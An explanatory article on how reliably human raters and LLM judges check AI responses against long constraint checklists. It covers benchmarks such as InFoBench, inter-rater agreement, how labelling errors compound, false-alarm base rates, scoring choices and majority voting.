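# How well people can check whether an AI response meets many constraints

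## What does a rater do when an instruction carries many constraints?

Instruction-following evaluation means judging whether an AI system's response does what the user asked. Users often ask for several things at once, such as a topic, a length, a layout, a tone, and a word to avoid. These requirements are constraints, and the person who judges the response is a rater. A rater with twelve constraints has to make twelve decisions before she can call the response correct. Language models now do much of this judging too, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

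Much of the human rating is contract work. OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The workforce described in bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) includes professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The same person may write grading standards on one job and apply someone else's on another. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, through two jobs at Mercor. The company sells training data and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one job, Katya and several hundred others made up questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. On the other, she read conversations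 between a chatbot and real users and graded how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

Developers convert raters' verdicts into a reward, a number that training pushes the model to raise. Researchers also need the verdicts for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test instructions for comparing models. Companies also pay people to monitor products already on the market. Thousands of workers employed through the contractor GlobalLogic rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products, according to Guardian reporting quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One of them described doing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. If such a task had twenty constraints, the rater would have thirty seconds per constraint, including reading time.

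### Eight questions about ten hotel reviews

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that breaks each of its 500 instructions into questions a rater can answer yes or no. A constraint rewritten as such a question is a criterion, and the criteria for one instruction make up its checklist, which many researchers call a rubric.

In one of these instructions, the user wants ten hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each one sentence long and from a different customer. Every review has to open with the word CUSTOMER and the customer's number. A two-sentence summary at the end should cover the general sentiment and the main points. Qin and colleagues turned this instruction into eight questions, which are shortened here and listed with the work each one involves.

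| Criterion | Kind of work | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain hotel reviews? | Classify | Recognise what kind of text it is |
| Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers? | Count | Count the reviews and make sure no customer turns up twice |
| Is each review one sentence long? | Count | Count sentences, ten times over |
| Are five positive and five negative? | Classify, then count | Sort every review by its sentiment and add up both piles |
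| Does each open with CUSTOMER and a number? | Search | Look at the start of every review |
| Does a summary follow the reviews? | Search | Find the summary and check where it stands |
| Is the summary two sentences long? | Count | Count once |
| Does it capture the sentiment and key points? | Interpret | Hold the summary against all ten reviews |

This sorting is rough. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test set for LLM judges, uses eight finer types, also based on the judgment that a check requires. Its numeric constraints require counting. Checking for a particular word or piece of information is a search, and deciding whether a text is a table or an itinerary is mostly classification. Style, faithfulness to a source and factual correctness need interpretation. About a tenth of its 653 constraints have more than one type, and the hotel question about positive and negative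 reviews surely would too.

The rater has more to do than the eight criteria suggest. She must check length, sentiment and opening word separately for each of ten reviews, which alone takes thirty checks. Qin and colleagues also require every review to comply, so if one runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about sentence length is NO. The rater can stop checking length once she finds a review that is too long, but she can only answer YES after going through all ten. The question about key points has no such clear stopping point, since she has to decide which points were key, and another careful reader might choose differently.

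Some raters give a whole-response judgment, a single score or verdict, instead of filling in a checklist. They have the same constraints to check, but nobody can tell afterwards which ones they checked.

### What makes an instruction hard to check

The number of constraints is the obvious difficulty and the easiest to measure, but it tends to get mixed up with three others: how the constraints depend on one another, how vague they are, and how much text the rater must search for evidence. These difficulties don't necessarily increase together. In Lee and colleagues' material, one group of instructions averages 6.5 constraints in 60 words, and another averages 4.5 constraints in 228 words. If raters did worse on one group, that would be weak evidence about the effect of the number of constraints alone.

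*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) sorts instructions by how their constraints combine. In the simplest type, And, every constraint applies at once and the rater can check them in any order. In a Chain, the model has to complete several tasks in sequence, and a later task may build on the output of an earlier one. In a Selection, a condition determines which constraints apply. For example, one instruction asks the model to introduce a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. A rater checking a response about the *Mona Lisa* must first work out which language is required, because the painting contains no animal and even a flawless English description would be a violation. Selections can also be nested inside other Selections. Wen and colleagues sampled 600 instructions from a large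 chat service, half from individuals and half from business and research users, and the professional half contained more conditional and nested instructions.

Dependence also affects how many violations a single mistake produces. Wen and colleagues apply a strict rule: once a response fails a question, it fails every question that depends on it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user wanted an age rating for a violent video game, with an explanation of at most 50 characters and no emotional attitude. The model gave only the rating, and human annotators recorded three violations, for the missing explanation, its length and its tone. Read literally, though, a missing explanation is under 50 characters, so a rater who reasoned that way would disagree with the annotators about length without having misread the response. Raters need to know the convention before they start, and the longer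 the chain of dependent constraints, the more verdicts it affects.

A short instruction can be harder to judge than a long one if its criteria are vague. In another hotel example from Qin and colleagues, which has only three criteria, the user wants a questionnaire to help guests write reviews. One criterion is whether the questionnaire is helpful, and raters have no agreed test for that. "Around 250 words" and "appealing" cause similar trouble. For 50 of the instructions, three experts independently judged five responses on every question. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, one expert disagreed with the other two on at least two of the five responses. Some of the disagreement must be error, but more careful reading will not remove disagreement that comes from vague wording.

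The ten hotel reviews and their summary give the rater only half a page of text to search. Checking the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with files and tools, can involve far more. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, has 50 simulated client cases with 1,789 files in total, about 36 per case. The rater may need several of those files to verify one sentence in the agent's final advice.

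The logical form of a constraint also affects how much a rater has to search. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tags each of the 642 constraints in its library by whether it requires something, forbids it, requires it only under a condition, and so on. One example requires the agent to write a short summary on completion, and another bans generated cache files. The rater can stop looking once she finds the summary, but to be sure there are no cache files, she has to look everywhere one could be.

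### Constraints that nobody wrote down

All the hotel constraints are explicit because the user stated them. An implicit constraint is one that a competent reader would infer. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user who tells an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may well want emergency contacts to get through, even though silencing the phone completely would satisfy everything the user said.

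The rater has to supply part of the checklist herself. Surge AI describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The tax break she hoped for excludes up to $250,000 of gains and requires the seller to have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly found that both dates would satisfy the residence requirement, but it didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale were delayed. A rater would miss this omission if she checked only the explicit question, or if she knew no tax law, however patiently she read.

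*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion in its checklists as explicit or implicit, and separately as objective or subjective. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, but a criterion can be implicit and quite objective, like Anna's deadline, or explicit and subjective, like the request for a helpful questionnaire.

### Misses, false alarms and gold labels

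A rater can make two kinds of error on a criterion. A miss is marking a violated constraint as satisfied, as when the seventh hotel review has two sentences and she passes it. A false alarm is marking a satisfied constraint as violated, as when all ten reviews are fine but she mistakes the full stop in "CUSTOMER 7." for the end of a sentence and fails the response. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, a miss rewards the model for breaking the user's instruction, and a false alarm withholds reward for following it.

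Both definitions presuppose a right answer, the gold label. Sometimes anyone can establish it. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, accepted a 17-character string as exactly 20 characters long, an error anyone can confirm by counting. For most criteria, though, the gold label comes from people. InFoBench uses the majority vote of three experts, so whenever they split two to one, the dissenting expert has by definition committed a miss or a false alarm. That seems fair for a criterion like "exactly 10 reviews", but for "helpful" it may only mean that the expert was outvoted.

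Researchers therefore also measure how far raters agree with one another. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who tick "satisfied" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this. For two raters the formula is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the share of criteria on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

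Suppose two raters judge the same 100 criteria. Both mark 80 as satisfied and 10 as violated, and they disagree on the remaining 10, five in each direction. Observed agreement is therefore 0.90. Each rater has marked 85 criteria as satisfied and 15 as violated, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each rater had marked half the criteria as satisfied, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90 per cent observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

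A lopsided mix of labels is the realistic case. Of the 653 gold labels in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial". A rater who answered "yes" every time without reading the responses would match 85 per cent of the labels and miss every violation.

Researchers usually measure agreement among three or more raters with Fleiss' kappa, which works on the same principle. Three human annotators in the same project reached 0.88, with pairwise values between 0.81 and 0.93. Qin and colleagues use a scale on which anything above 0.80 is almost perfect agreement. This is good evidence that people can agree closely when they judge one constraint at a time, but it rests on a tenth of 141 instructions, with fewer than five constraints each on average. It is also evidence only of agreement, since two raters who both overlook the long seventh review will agree on a wrong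 judgment.

### How many constraints instructions now carry

InFoBench has two sets of instructions. Instructions in the easier set, which comes from an earlier collection, have 2.7 constraints on average. Those in the harder set, which Qin and colleagues wrote, have 6.3, and crowd workers matched the experts' labels less often on that set. Number constraints also make up a larger share of the type labels in the harder set, 19 per cent (411 of 2,174) compared with 1 per cent (8 of 792), so a rater who moved from the easier set to the harder one would have to do much more counting.

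By June 2026 the lists were much longer. The instructions from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI each come with 10 to 40 criteria (median 19). Domain experts wrote them for tasks such as business documents and schedules, and the criteria are used both to compare and to train models.

The increase from 6 to 19 somewhat overstates the change. InFoBench mainly covers requirements the user stated, while the newer checklists also include implicit ones that a rater in 2024 might have considered without anyone writing them down. Benchmark designers also divide instructions into criteria of different sizes, and the hotel criterion about ten reviews from ten different customers could easily have been two. They choose how difficult a benchmark is, too, so these figures are a poor guide to what ordinary users ask for.

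Not all the lists have grown. In the benchmark *ComplexIF* (November 2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues use 1 to 20 criteria per task, with a median of 6, where an LLM judge does most of the checking. Where a program does all of it, they use only 1 to 3 constraints. They note that most tasks in existing benchmarks still have one or two constraints.

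## How do small checking errors add up?

A rater with a 19-item checklist has more chances to make a mistake than a rater with six items. Even if raters are just as accurate on each constraint of a long list as on each constraint of a short one, they are less likely to get the entire long list right. This accumulation of errors follows from arithmetic. People often confuse it with a separate claim, that accuracy on each constraint falls as the list grows, perhaps because raters tire or lose their place. We would need data on raters to establish whether that happens.

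For the arithmetic, let e be the chance that the rater labels a constraint wrongly. She gets one constraint right with probability 1 − e, two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on:

P(all n labels right) = (1 − e)^n

If the checker's error rate, e, stays at 2 per cent per constraint, she gets every label right 90 per cent of the time with 5 constraints, 82 per cent with 10, 67 per cent with 20 and 45 per cent with 40.

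The formula assumes that every constraint has one right answer, that e is the same for all constraints and doesn't depend on n, and that errors are independent, so a mistake on one constraint doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. A rater might be tired on one response in ten, mislabel a fifth of the constraints in those responses, and make no mistakes in the rest. Her average error rate would still be 2 per cent, but she would get all 20 labels right on about 90 per cent of responses, because her errors would be concentrated in a few of them. Another rater might always label nineteen constraints correctly but get the twentieth, a confusing one, wrong 40 per cent of the time. Her average would also be 2 per cent, but she would get all 20 right only 60 per cent of the time. That is the lowest possible figure for this average,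 because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the expected number of errors, which is n × e, or 0.4 per response, whether or not errors are independent. The formula's 67 per cent is therefore towards the low end of what is possible with a 2 per cent error rate.

In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two investment bankers independently judge 2,464 criteria about the spreadsheets, slides and documents that AI agents had produced for 24 banking tasks. The bankers agreed on 92.1 per cent of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. That is about eight disagreements on the median task, which had 104 criteria. Each verdict was either "met" or "unmet", so one banker must have been wrong each time they disagreed, and their average error rate was at least about 4 per cent. If errors were independent, a banker with a 4 per cent error rate would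 judge all 104 criteria correctly on only one or two tasks in a hundred.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

So far we have treated misses and false alarms the same. To separate them, suppose a rater catches 80% of violations (a sensitivity of 0.80) and correctly passes 97% of satisfied constraints (a specificity of 0.97). These figures are invented for illustration. We again assume that they hold for every constraint and that her errors are independent. We also assume that she fails a response if she marks any constraint as violated.

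A checker who wrongly flags 3 per cent of satisfied constraints will pass a response that meets all 20 of its constraints only if she raises no false alarms. If her errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.97^20, or 0.54, so she wrongly fails such a response 46 per cent of the time. Her sensitivity doesn't affect this result because the response has no violations to detect.

If the response has one violation, she wrongly passes it only when she misses the violation and also raises no false alarm on the other 19 constraints. The probability is 0.20 × 0.97^19, or 0.11, so she correctly fails the response 89 per cent of the time. This looks like careful work, until one asks what she marked:

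- In 45 per cent of cases she marks the violation and nothing else.
- In 35 per cent she marks the violation along with at least one constraint that was fine.
- In 9 per cent she misses the violation and fails the response over something that was fine.

So about half of her correct verdicts include at least one mistaken mark. A rater with the same specificity who never detected a violation would still mark 44 per cent of these responses as failing.

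| Constraints | All labels right, if e = 2% | Flawless response wrongly failed | Response with one violation correctly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 14% | 82% |
| 10 | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| 20 | 67% | 46% | 89% |
| 40 | 45% | 70% | 94% |

*The last two columns use a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97.*

The last column rises with the length of the list because a longer list gives the rater more chances to fail the response by accident. She is no better at finding violations. A researcher who tested raters mostly on defective responses, and scored only the final verdict, could conclude that long lists make people more accurate. An accidental fail does no harm here if the developer uses only the pass or fail verdict, but if he also tells the model which constraint it broke, he will often name the wrong one.

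### When violations are rare

How far to trust a mark of "violated" depends on the rater and also on how many violations there are to find. Let the same rater judge 10,000 constraints of which 500, or 5 per cent, are violated. She catches 400 of the 500 and raises 285 false alarms on the other 9,500, so 400 of her 685 marks, or 58 per cent, are real violations. If only 100 of the 10,000 are violated, she catches 80 and raises 297 false alarms, and just 21 per cent of her marks are real. Her sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. (This is itself an assumption, as people may look less carefully when there is seldom anything to find.)

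Her marks of "satisfied" are very reliable by comparison. With 5 per cent violations, about one in a hundred is wrong, mostly because nearly everything is satisfied. With 1 per cent violations, her plain accuracy is 96.8 per cent, below the 99 per cent of someone who ticks "satisfied" every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks her higher, as it should, at 0.885 compared with 0.50.

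LLM judges show the same problem on real constraints. On the constraints collected by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning matched 85.5 per cent of the gold labels, only half a percentage point more than always answering "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning matched 82.8 per cent, but it scored highest on a measure that gives "yes", "partial" and "no" equal weight. Someone choosing a judge by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the wrong one for finding violations.

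*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested LLMs on a related task, finding faulty entries in bibliographies. More than half the entries in the test set were faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the sound ones, so about seven in eight of its flags were correct. If only 2 per cent of entries were faulty, the same rates would mean that about one flag in nine was correct. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged 70 per cent of sound entries, only one flag in 39 would be correct. Kim and colleagues argue that the false-alarm rate decides whether such a checker is usable, because a person has to review every flag.

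In most instruction-following benchmarks, failures are still common enough that most of the hypothetical rater's failure marks would be correct. About 15 per cent of the gold labels in Lee and colleagues' material are "no" or "partial", and the bankers' final labels mark 34 per cent of criteria as unmet. At those rates, 82 and 93 per cent of the rater's failure marks, respectively, would be correct. A larger share would be wrong as models improve, or when someone monitors a product that rarely breaks its rules.

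### Share of constraints met, or all or nothing

Once the rater has filled in her checklists, someone has to turn them into a score. Qin and colleagues use the share of criteria met, which they call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of criteria for instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j of that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The formula divides the number of criteria met across all instructions by the total number of criteria. Every criterion has equal weight, so an instruction with 15 criteria counts three times as much as one with five.

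The alternative is an all-or-nothing pass, where a response scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Mehta and colleagues use this score to rank models, and the best one passed only 40.4 per cent of their tasks. For training, they instead reward the share of criteria met, because a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria deserves a higher reward than one that meets 15, and an all-or-nothing score would give both zero. They note that small chances of failure per criterion "compound rapidly". They are describing the model's failures, but a rater's errors accumulate by the same formula. If failures were independent and every task had 19 criteria, a model that met each criterion 95 per cent of the time would pass about 38 per cent of the tasks.

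Rater error affects the two scores very differently. Write θ for the true share of constraints met. The rater marks a constraint as satisfied either because it is and she passes it, or because it isn't and she misses the violation, so on average

measured share = specificity × θ + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − θ)

For the invented rater, the measured share is 0.97θ + 0.20(1 − θ). A model that meets 95 per cent of constraints gets a measured share of 93 per cent, and one that meets 60 per cent gets 66. Her misses raise the score and her false alarms lower it, and the two cancel at a true share of 87 per cent. Models below that share look better than they are, models above it look worse, and the gap between any two models shrinks by about a quarter. The formula uses average error rates, and the errors don't have to be independent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive it for LLM judges in *How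 to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but it applies to human raters too. Their "sensitivity" and "specificity" are the other way round because they count a correct response as the positive case.

These errors distort the all-or-nothing score much more. If this rater judged a perfect model on tasks with 20 constraints, the measured pass rate would be 54 per cent. If a model instead meets each constraint with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it truly passes 36 per cent of tasks, but the rater reports 24 per cent. The rater is off by two percentage points on the share of constraints met and by twelve on the pass rate. For a model that meets 99 per cent of constraints, the true pass rate is 82 per cent and the measured one is 46 per cent. The better model still scores higher, so a ranking may be correct even when the measured pass rates are far from the true ones.

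Even so, the share of requirements met is not the better score for every purpose. A tax plan that meets 19 of 20 requirements but misses a legal deadline would score 95 per cent, which overstates its usefulness. But reporting all-or-nothing passes requires raters with a much lower false-alarm rate.

An analyst can also correct the share afterwards by solving the equation for θ, a method that Lee, Zeng and colleagues take from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For the invented rater, the analyst subtracts 0.20 from the measured share and divides the result by 0.77. In practice, the rater's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from responses that already have gold labels, which adds uncertainty. In one example with rates of 0.7 and 0.9, Lee, Zeng and colleagues need about 200 such responses to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Correcting a pass rate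 is harder because the chance that the rater passes a flawless response falls from 86 per cent with 5 constraints to 54 per cent with 20, so an estimate made on short lists would be wrong for long ones. Either correction fixes only the average, and any single response that received the wrong reward in training keeps it.

### Three raters and a vote

The usual remedy is to ask three people and take the majority answer on each constraint. If each rater is right with probability p, and their errors are independent of one another, then the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

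P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.98, this gives 99.9 per cent. Over 20 constraints, the chance that every label is right rises from 67 to 98 per cent. That would nearly solve the problem, but it would take three times as much checking.

Majority voting reduces misses by a smaller proportion than false alarms, because raters start out less accurate on violations. If three independent raters each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, their majority vote has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.997. The vote wrongly fails a flawless 20-constraint response 5 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a single rater, but it still misses one violation in ten. Voting makes accuracy worse when each rater is more likely than not to be wrong. If only 40 per cent of raters notice a well-hidden violation, the majority catches it 35 per cent of the time.

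All of this depends on the strong assumption that raters make errors independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of methods for combining labels, notes that majority voting also assumes the raters are equally reliable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a labelling error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the rater, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Voting is good at reducing the noise, since three people rarely lose concentration at the same sentence. It also reduces errors from habits if the raters' habits differ. It can't correct errors on an item that misleads everyone, such as a request for "around 250 words" that all three raters read more strictly than the user meant.

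Even a small amount of shared error makes a majority vote much less reliable. If each rater's error rate stays at 2 per cent but half of it comes from constraints that all three get wrong together, the majority gets all 20 labels right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when errors are independent. Adding raters barely helps, since even an unlimited number could not get past 82 per cent.

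Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among LLM judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli converts the overlap in their errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. It was right on 72 per cent of the items, where independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

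People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 2.3 to 2.6. The estimate is rough and probably overstates how independent people's errors are. The gold label was the majority view of the same group, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

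An experiment on a different task gives some evidence about whether people miss the same things. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs. Half worked in teams of three that voted, and half in teams where each member reviewed the previous one's work. Compared with individuals, the teams marked fewer things that weren't solar panels, but they didn't find significantly more of the panels. Teams that voted didn't find significantly more than teams that reviewed, either. If misses had been independent, voting should have recovered some of them, so everyone probably overlooked the same panels, those in shadow or against ground of a similar colour. With only eight teams, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest gain.

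On constraint checking itself, Qin and colleagues report that the majority vote of three crowd workers matched the experts' labels 84 per cent of the time. If the workers' errors were independent, each worker was right about 75 per cent of the time. The workers may equally have been more accurate but shared many of their errors, and the published figure is consistent with both. Either way, the vote's 16 per cent error rate is far higher than the 0.1 per cent calculated above.

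### What would show that accuracy per constraint falls

None of these calculations depends on the rater getting worse as the list gets longer, so a fall in the number of fully correct checklists is no evidence that she does. To show that accuracy per constraint falls, an experimenter would have to give raters the same constraints on the same responses, sometimes in a short list and sometimes in a long one, and compare sensitivity and specificity on the constraints that appear in both. Comparing easy instructions with hard ones would not show this, because the hard ones also involve more counting and more text. If accuracy per constraint did fall, fully correct checklists would be even rarer. A rater whose accuracy per constraint fell from 98 per cent on short lists to 96 per cent on lists of 20 would get all 20 labels right 44 per cent of the time, instead of the 67 per cent expected if it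 had stayed at 98.

Such an experiment has to be large, because sensitivity can only be measured on violations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 at the usual significance level, it would need roughly 290 violated constraints in each condition. If 5 per cent of constraints are violated, each condition would need nearly 6,000 judgments. Planting extra violations would save money, but the raters would then no longer be looking for something rare.

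Dücker and colleagues ran this kind of comparison by having an LLM judge grade the same banking criteria in batches of different sizes. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were real. F1 was 0.870 with 4 criteria at a time, 0.880 with 16 and 0.858 with 64. The differences are small, and there is no steady decline. Lee and colleagues measured how often LLM judges changed their answers when asked the same question again. Most judges did so most often on instructions with just two constraints. This is weaker evidence, since the instructions differed in more than length and a judge can be consistently wrong. Neither result is strong evidence about people, who might tire over 64 criteria in a way that a model does not. To test this, the two bankers could judge the same criteria four at a time and 64 at a time.

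## Do raters make more errors, or take longer, as constraints are added?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people check the same response against a short list of constraints and a long one. In the closest comparison, Qin and colleagues found that raters did worse on instructions with more constraints, but those instructions also differed in other ways. The researchers were looking for a cheaper substitute for expert raters and weren't trying to measure the effect of list length.

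### Crowd workers on easy and hard instructions

Qin and colleagues took 25 instructions from their easy set, which averages 2.7 constraints per instruction, and 25 from their hard set, which averages 6.3. Five models responded to each instruction. Three experts in language technology set the gold labels by answering every question about every response. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, answered the same questions. Each task covered one instruction and its five responses. Three workers did each task, and their majority answer counted as the crowd's. GPT-4 also answered the questions as an LLM judge.

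| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task, over five responses | about 14 | about 31 |
| Crowd answers that matched the gold label | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-4 answers that matched the gold label | 93% | 87% |
| Total expert time | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Total crowd time | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| Pay per worker per task | $1 | $1 |

*The number of questions per task assumes that the sampled instructions are typical of their sets.*

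The crowd's error rate per question nearly doubled, from 10 to 19 per cent. If the workers' errors were independent, a single worker's accuracy fell from about 80 to about 72 per cent. Because the error rate is per question, having more questions to answer can't by itself explain the rise. People may check each constraint less accurately when there are more of them.

But GPT-4's error rate nearly doubled as well, from 7 to 13 per cent, and boredom can't explain that. The simplest explanation is that the questions in the hard set were harder for both people and GPT-4. GPT-4 isn't a perfect control, though. It could see its earlier answers as it worked through the questions, so a longer list could have affected it too. It also had different weaknesses from people, with particular trouble counting, and the hard set has far more counting. If people are better at counting, harder questions alone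 should have raised GPT-4's error rate by more than the crowd's. The two rose by about the same factor, so the longer list may also have raised the crowd's error rate, but we can't tell by how much.

Questions about content, such as whether a text mentions a given topic, also make up a larger share of the type labels in the easy set (65 per cent) than in the hard set (40 per cent). The average instruction is 18 words long in the easy set and 59 in the hard set, and the hard set's responses are probably longer too. However, the easy set has more of the vague criteria, which would make it harder to check. Comparing the two sets on content questions alone would remove some of these differences, but not the difference in length.

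The gold labels count as correct by definition, but the experts may also have made more errors on the hard set. Their lists were longer too, on subjects ranging from law to painting, and they looked things up online when they didn't know enough. Suppose the crowd was right 92 per cent of the time on both sets, while the experts' majority was right 98 per cent of the time on the easy set and 94 per cent on the hard one. If their errors were independent, the crowd would match the gold labels 90 per cent of the time on the easy set and 87 per cent on the hard one. Errors in the gold labels could therefore explain part of the fall in the crowd's measured accuracy, though they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

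The fall could also be larger than these figures show, because Qin and colleagues left out "unknown" answers, which workers could give if they lacked the knowledge to decide. If workers chose "unknown" more often on the hard set, 81 per cent is too high for that set. Each figure also comes from only 25 instructions, so a few confusing ones could have moved it by several points.

The crowd did not become much worse at comparing models. For each instruction, the answers show which of two models met more criteria, or whether they tied. The crowd agreed with the experts on 52 per cent of pairs in the easy set and 51 per cent in the hard set. However, the share of pairs where the crowd preferred the model that the experts had placed second rose from 11 to 17 per cent. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66 per cent of pairs in the easy set and only 52 per cent in the hard set. Ties are probably less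 common on longer lists, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable between sets, but they don't show that people in particular struggle with more constraints.

### Time and pay

Raters took longer in total on the hard set but spent less time on each question. Dividing the recorded hours by the approximate number of answers shows that experts took about 28 seconds per answer on the easy set and 24 on the hard set, while crowd workers took about 56 and 31 seconds.

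The workers seem to have hurried, and their pay gave them a reason to. They received a dollar per task regardless of its length, or about seven cents per answer on the easy set and three cents on the hard set. If their accuracy per question did fall, the cause may have been the pay rather than a limit on how many constraints a person can handle.

However, the recorded times are poor evidence that the crowd workers hurried. On the easy set, the workers took about 13 minutes per task and the experts about six, which is odd because the workers were paid by the task. Qin and colleagues took the workers' total from the platform's statistics and don't define it. If the clock ran from when a worker accepted a task until she submitted it, the total would include time spent reading the guidelines, taking breaks and leaving the task open in another tab. Suppose these took 9.6 minutes per task on both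 sets, and checking took 3.2 minutes on the easy set and 6.4 on the hard one. The totals would then be 12.8 and 16 minutes, as recorded, and the workers' checking time would have doubled, as the experts' time did.

The experts' hours are also uncertain, because the published total may include the time each expert spent giving every response an overall score from 1 to 5 before answering the questions. Even with perfect records, we should expect the time per question to fall somewhat on longer lists, because a rater has to read a response only once however many questions she answers about it. A drop in time per question therefore suggests carelessness only if it is larger than reading the response only once would explain.

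### One criterion and much more to read

A later study gave raters one criterion per item but varied how much text they had to search. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges against human labels on 2,458 items, each with one AI output and one criterion. In 1,615 items, the output was a research report averaging 7,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the other 843, it was a coding trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, averaging 49,400 tokens.

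An internal group and a group of hired professionals each labelled every item independently. Peng and colleagues chose the professionals by testing four teams on research reports and five on coding, then gave the most accurate team for each task further training. Under the guidelines, annotators had to consider the whole output and mark a criterion as satisfied only if they found positive evidence for it. The two groups agreed on 90.4 per cent of the items, with a kappa of 0.81. Peng and colleagues then rechecked every disagreement to settle the gold label.

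Averaged over the two groups, balanced accuracy was 94.5 per cent on the research reports and 90.5 per cent on the coding trajectories. (The best LLM judges scored about the same.) The number of constraints can't explain this drop, since there was always one. The length of the evidence might, but nearly all of the drop came from one group:

| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
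|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |

Only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were violated, so each missed violation lowered an annotator's score by roughly a third of a percentage point. The hired annotators' decline amounts to about two such misses, a negligible difference. They had to know Python, Linux and how agents use tools, and had passed a competitive trial. It seems that annotators selected this way can judge a single criterion almost as well when there is seven times as much text.

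This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence length either. Judging coding trajectories calls for different expertise from judging research reports, and the hired annotators may not have been the same people in both domains. The share of unmet criteria also differed greatly, at 61 per cent in the research reports and 17 per cent in the coding trajectories. Balanced accuracy adjusts the score for this difference, but not for any change in how carefully people look when violations are rare.

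The scores are probably a little too high as well. Peng and colleagues rechecked only the disagreements, so any mistake that both groups made counted as correct. They had also removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify (about 6 per cent of the original pool) and those that combined several independent conditions. A rater using an ordinary checklist would still have to judge both kinds.

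The annotation took about 500 person-hours for two labels on each of 2,458 items, or about six minutes per label, compared with roughly half a minute for the experts who judged InFoBench's much shorter responses. Reading 49,400 tokens would take most people over two hours, so the annotators must have searched for the relevant passages or remembered what they had read when they judged another criterion on the same trajectory. The 843 coding criteria come from only 210 tasks, so annotators had some opportunity to rely on memory. An annotator who judged four criteria on one trajectory in a row would in effect have been working through a short list.

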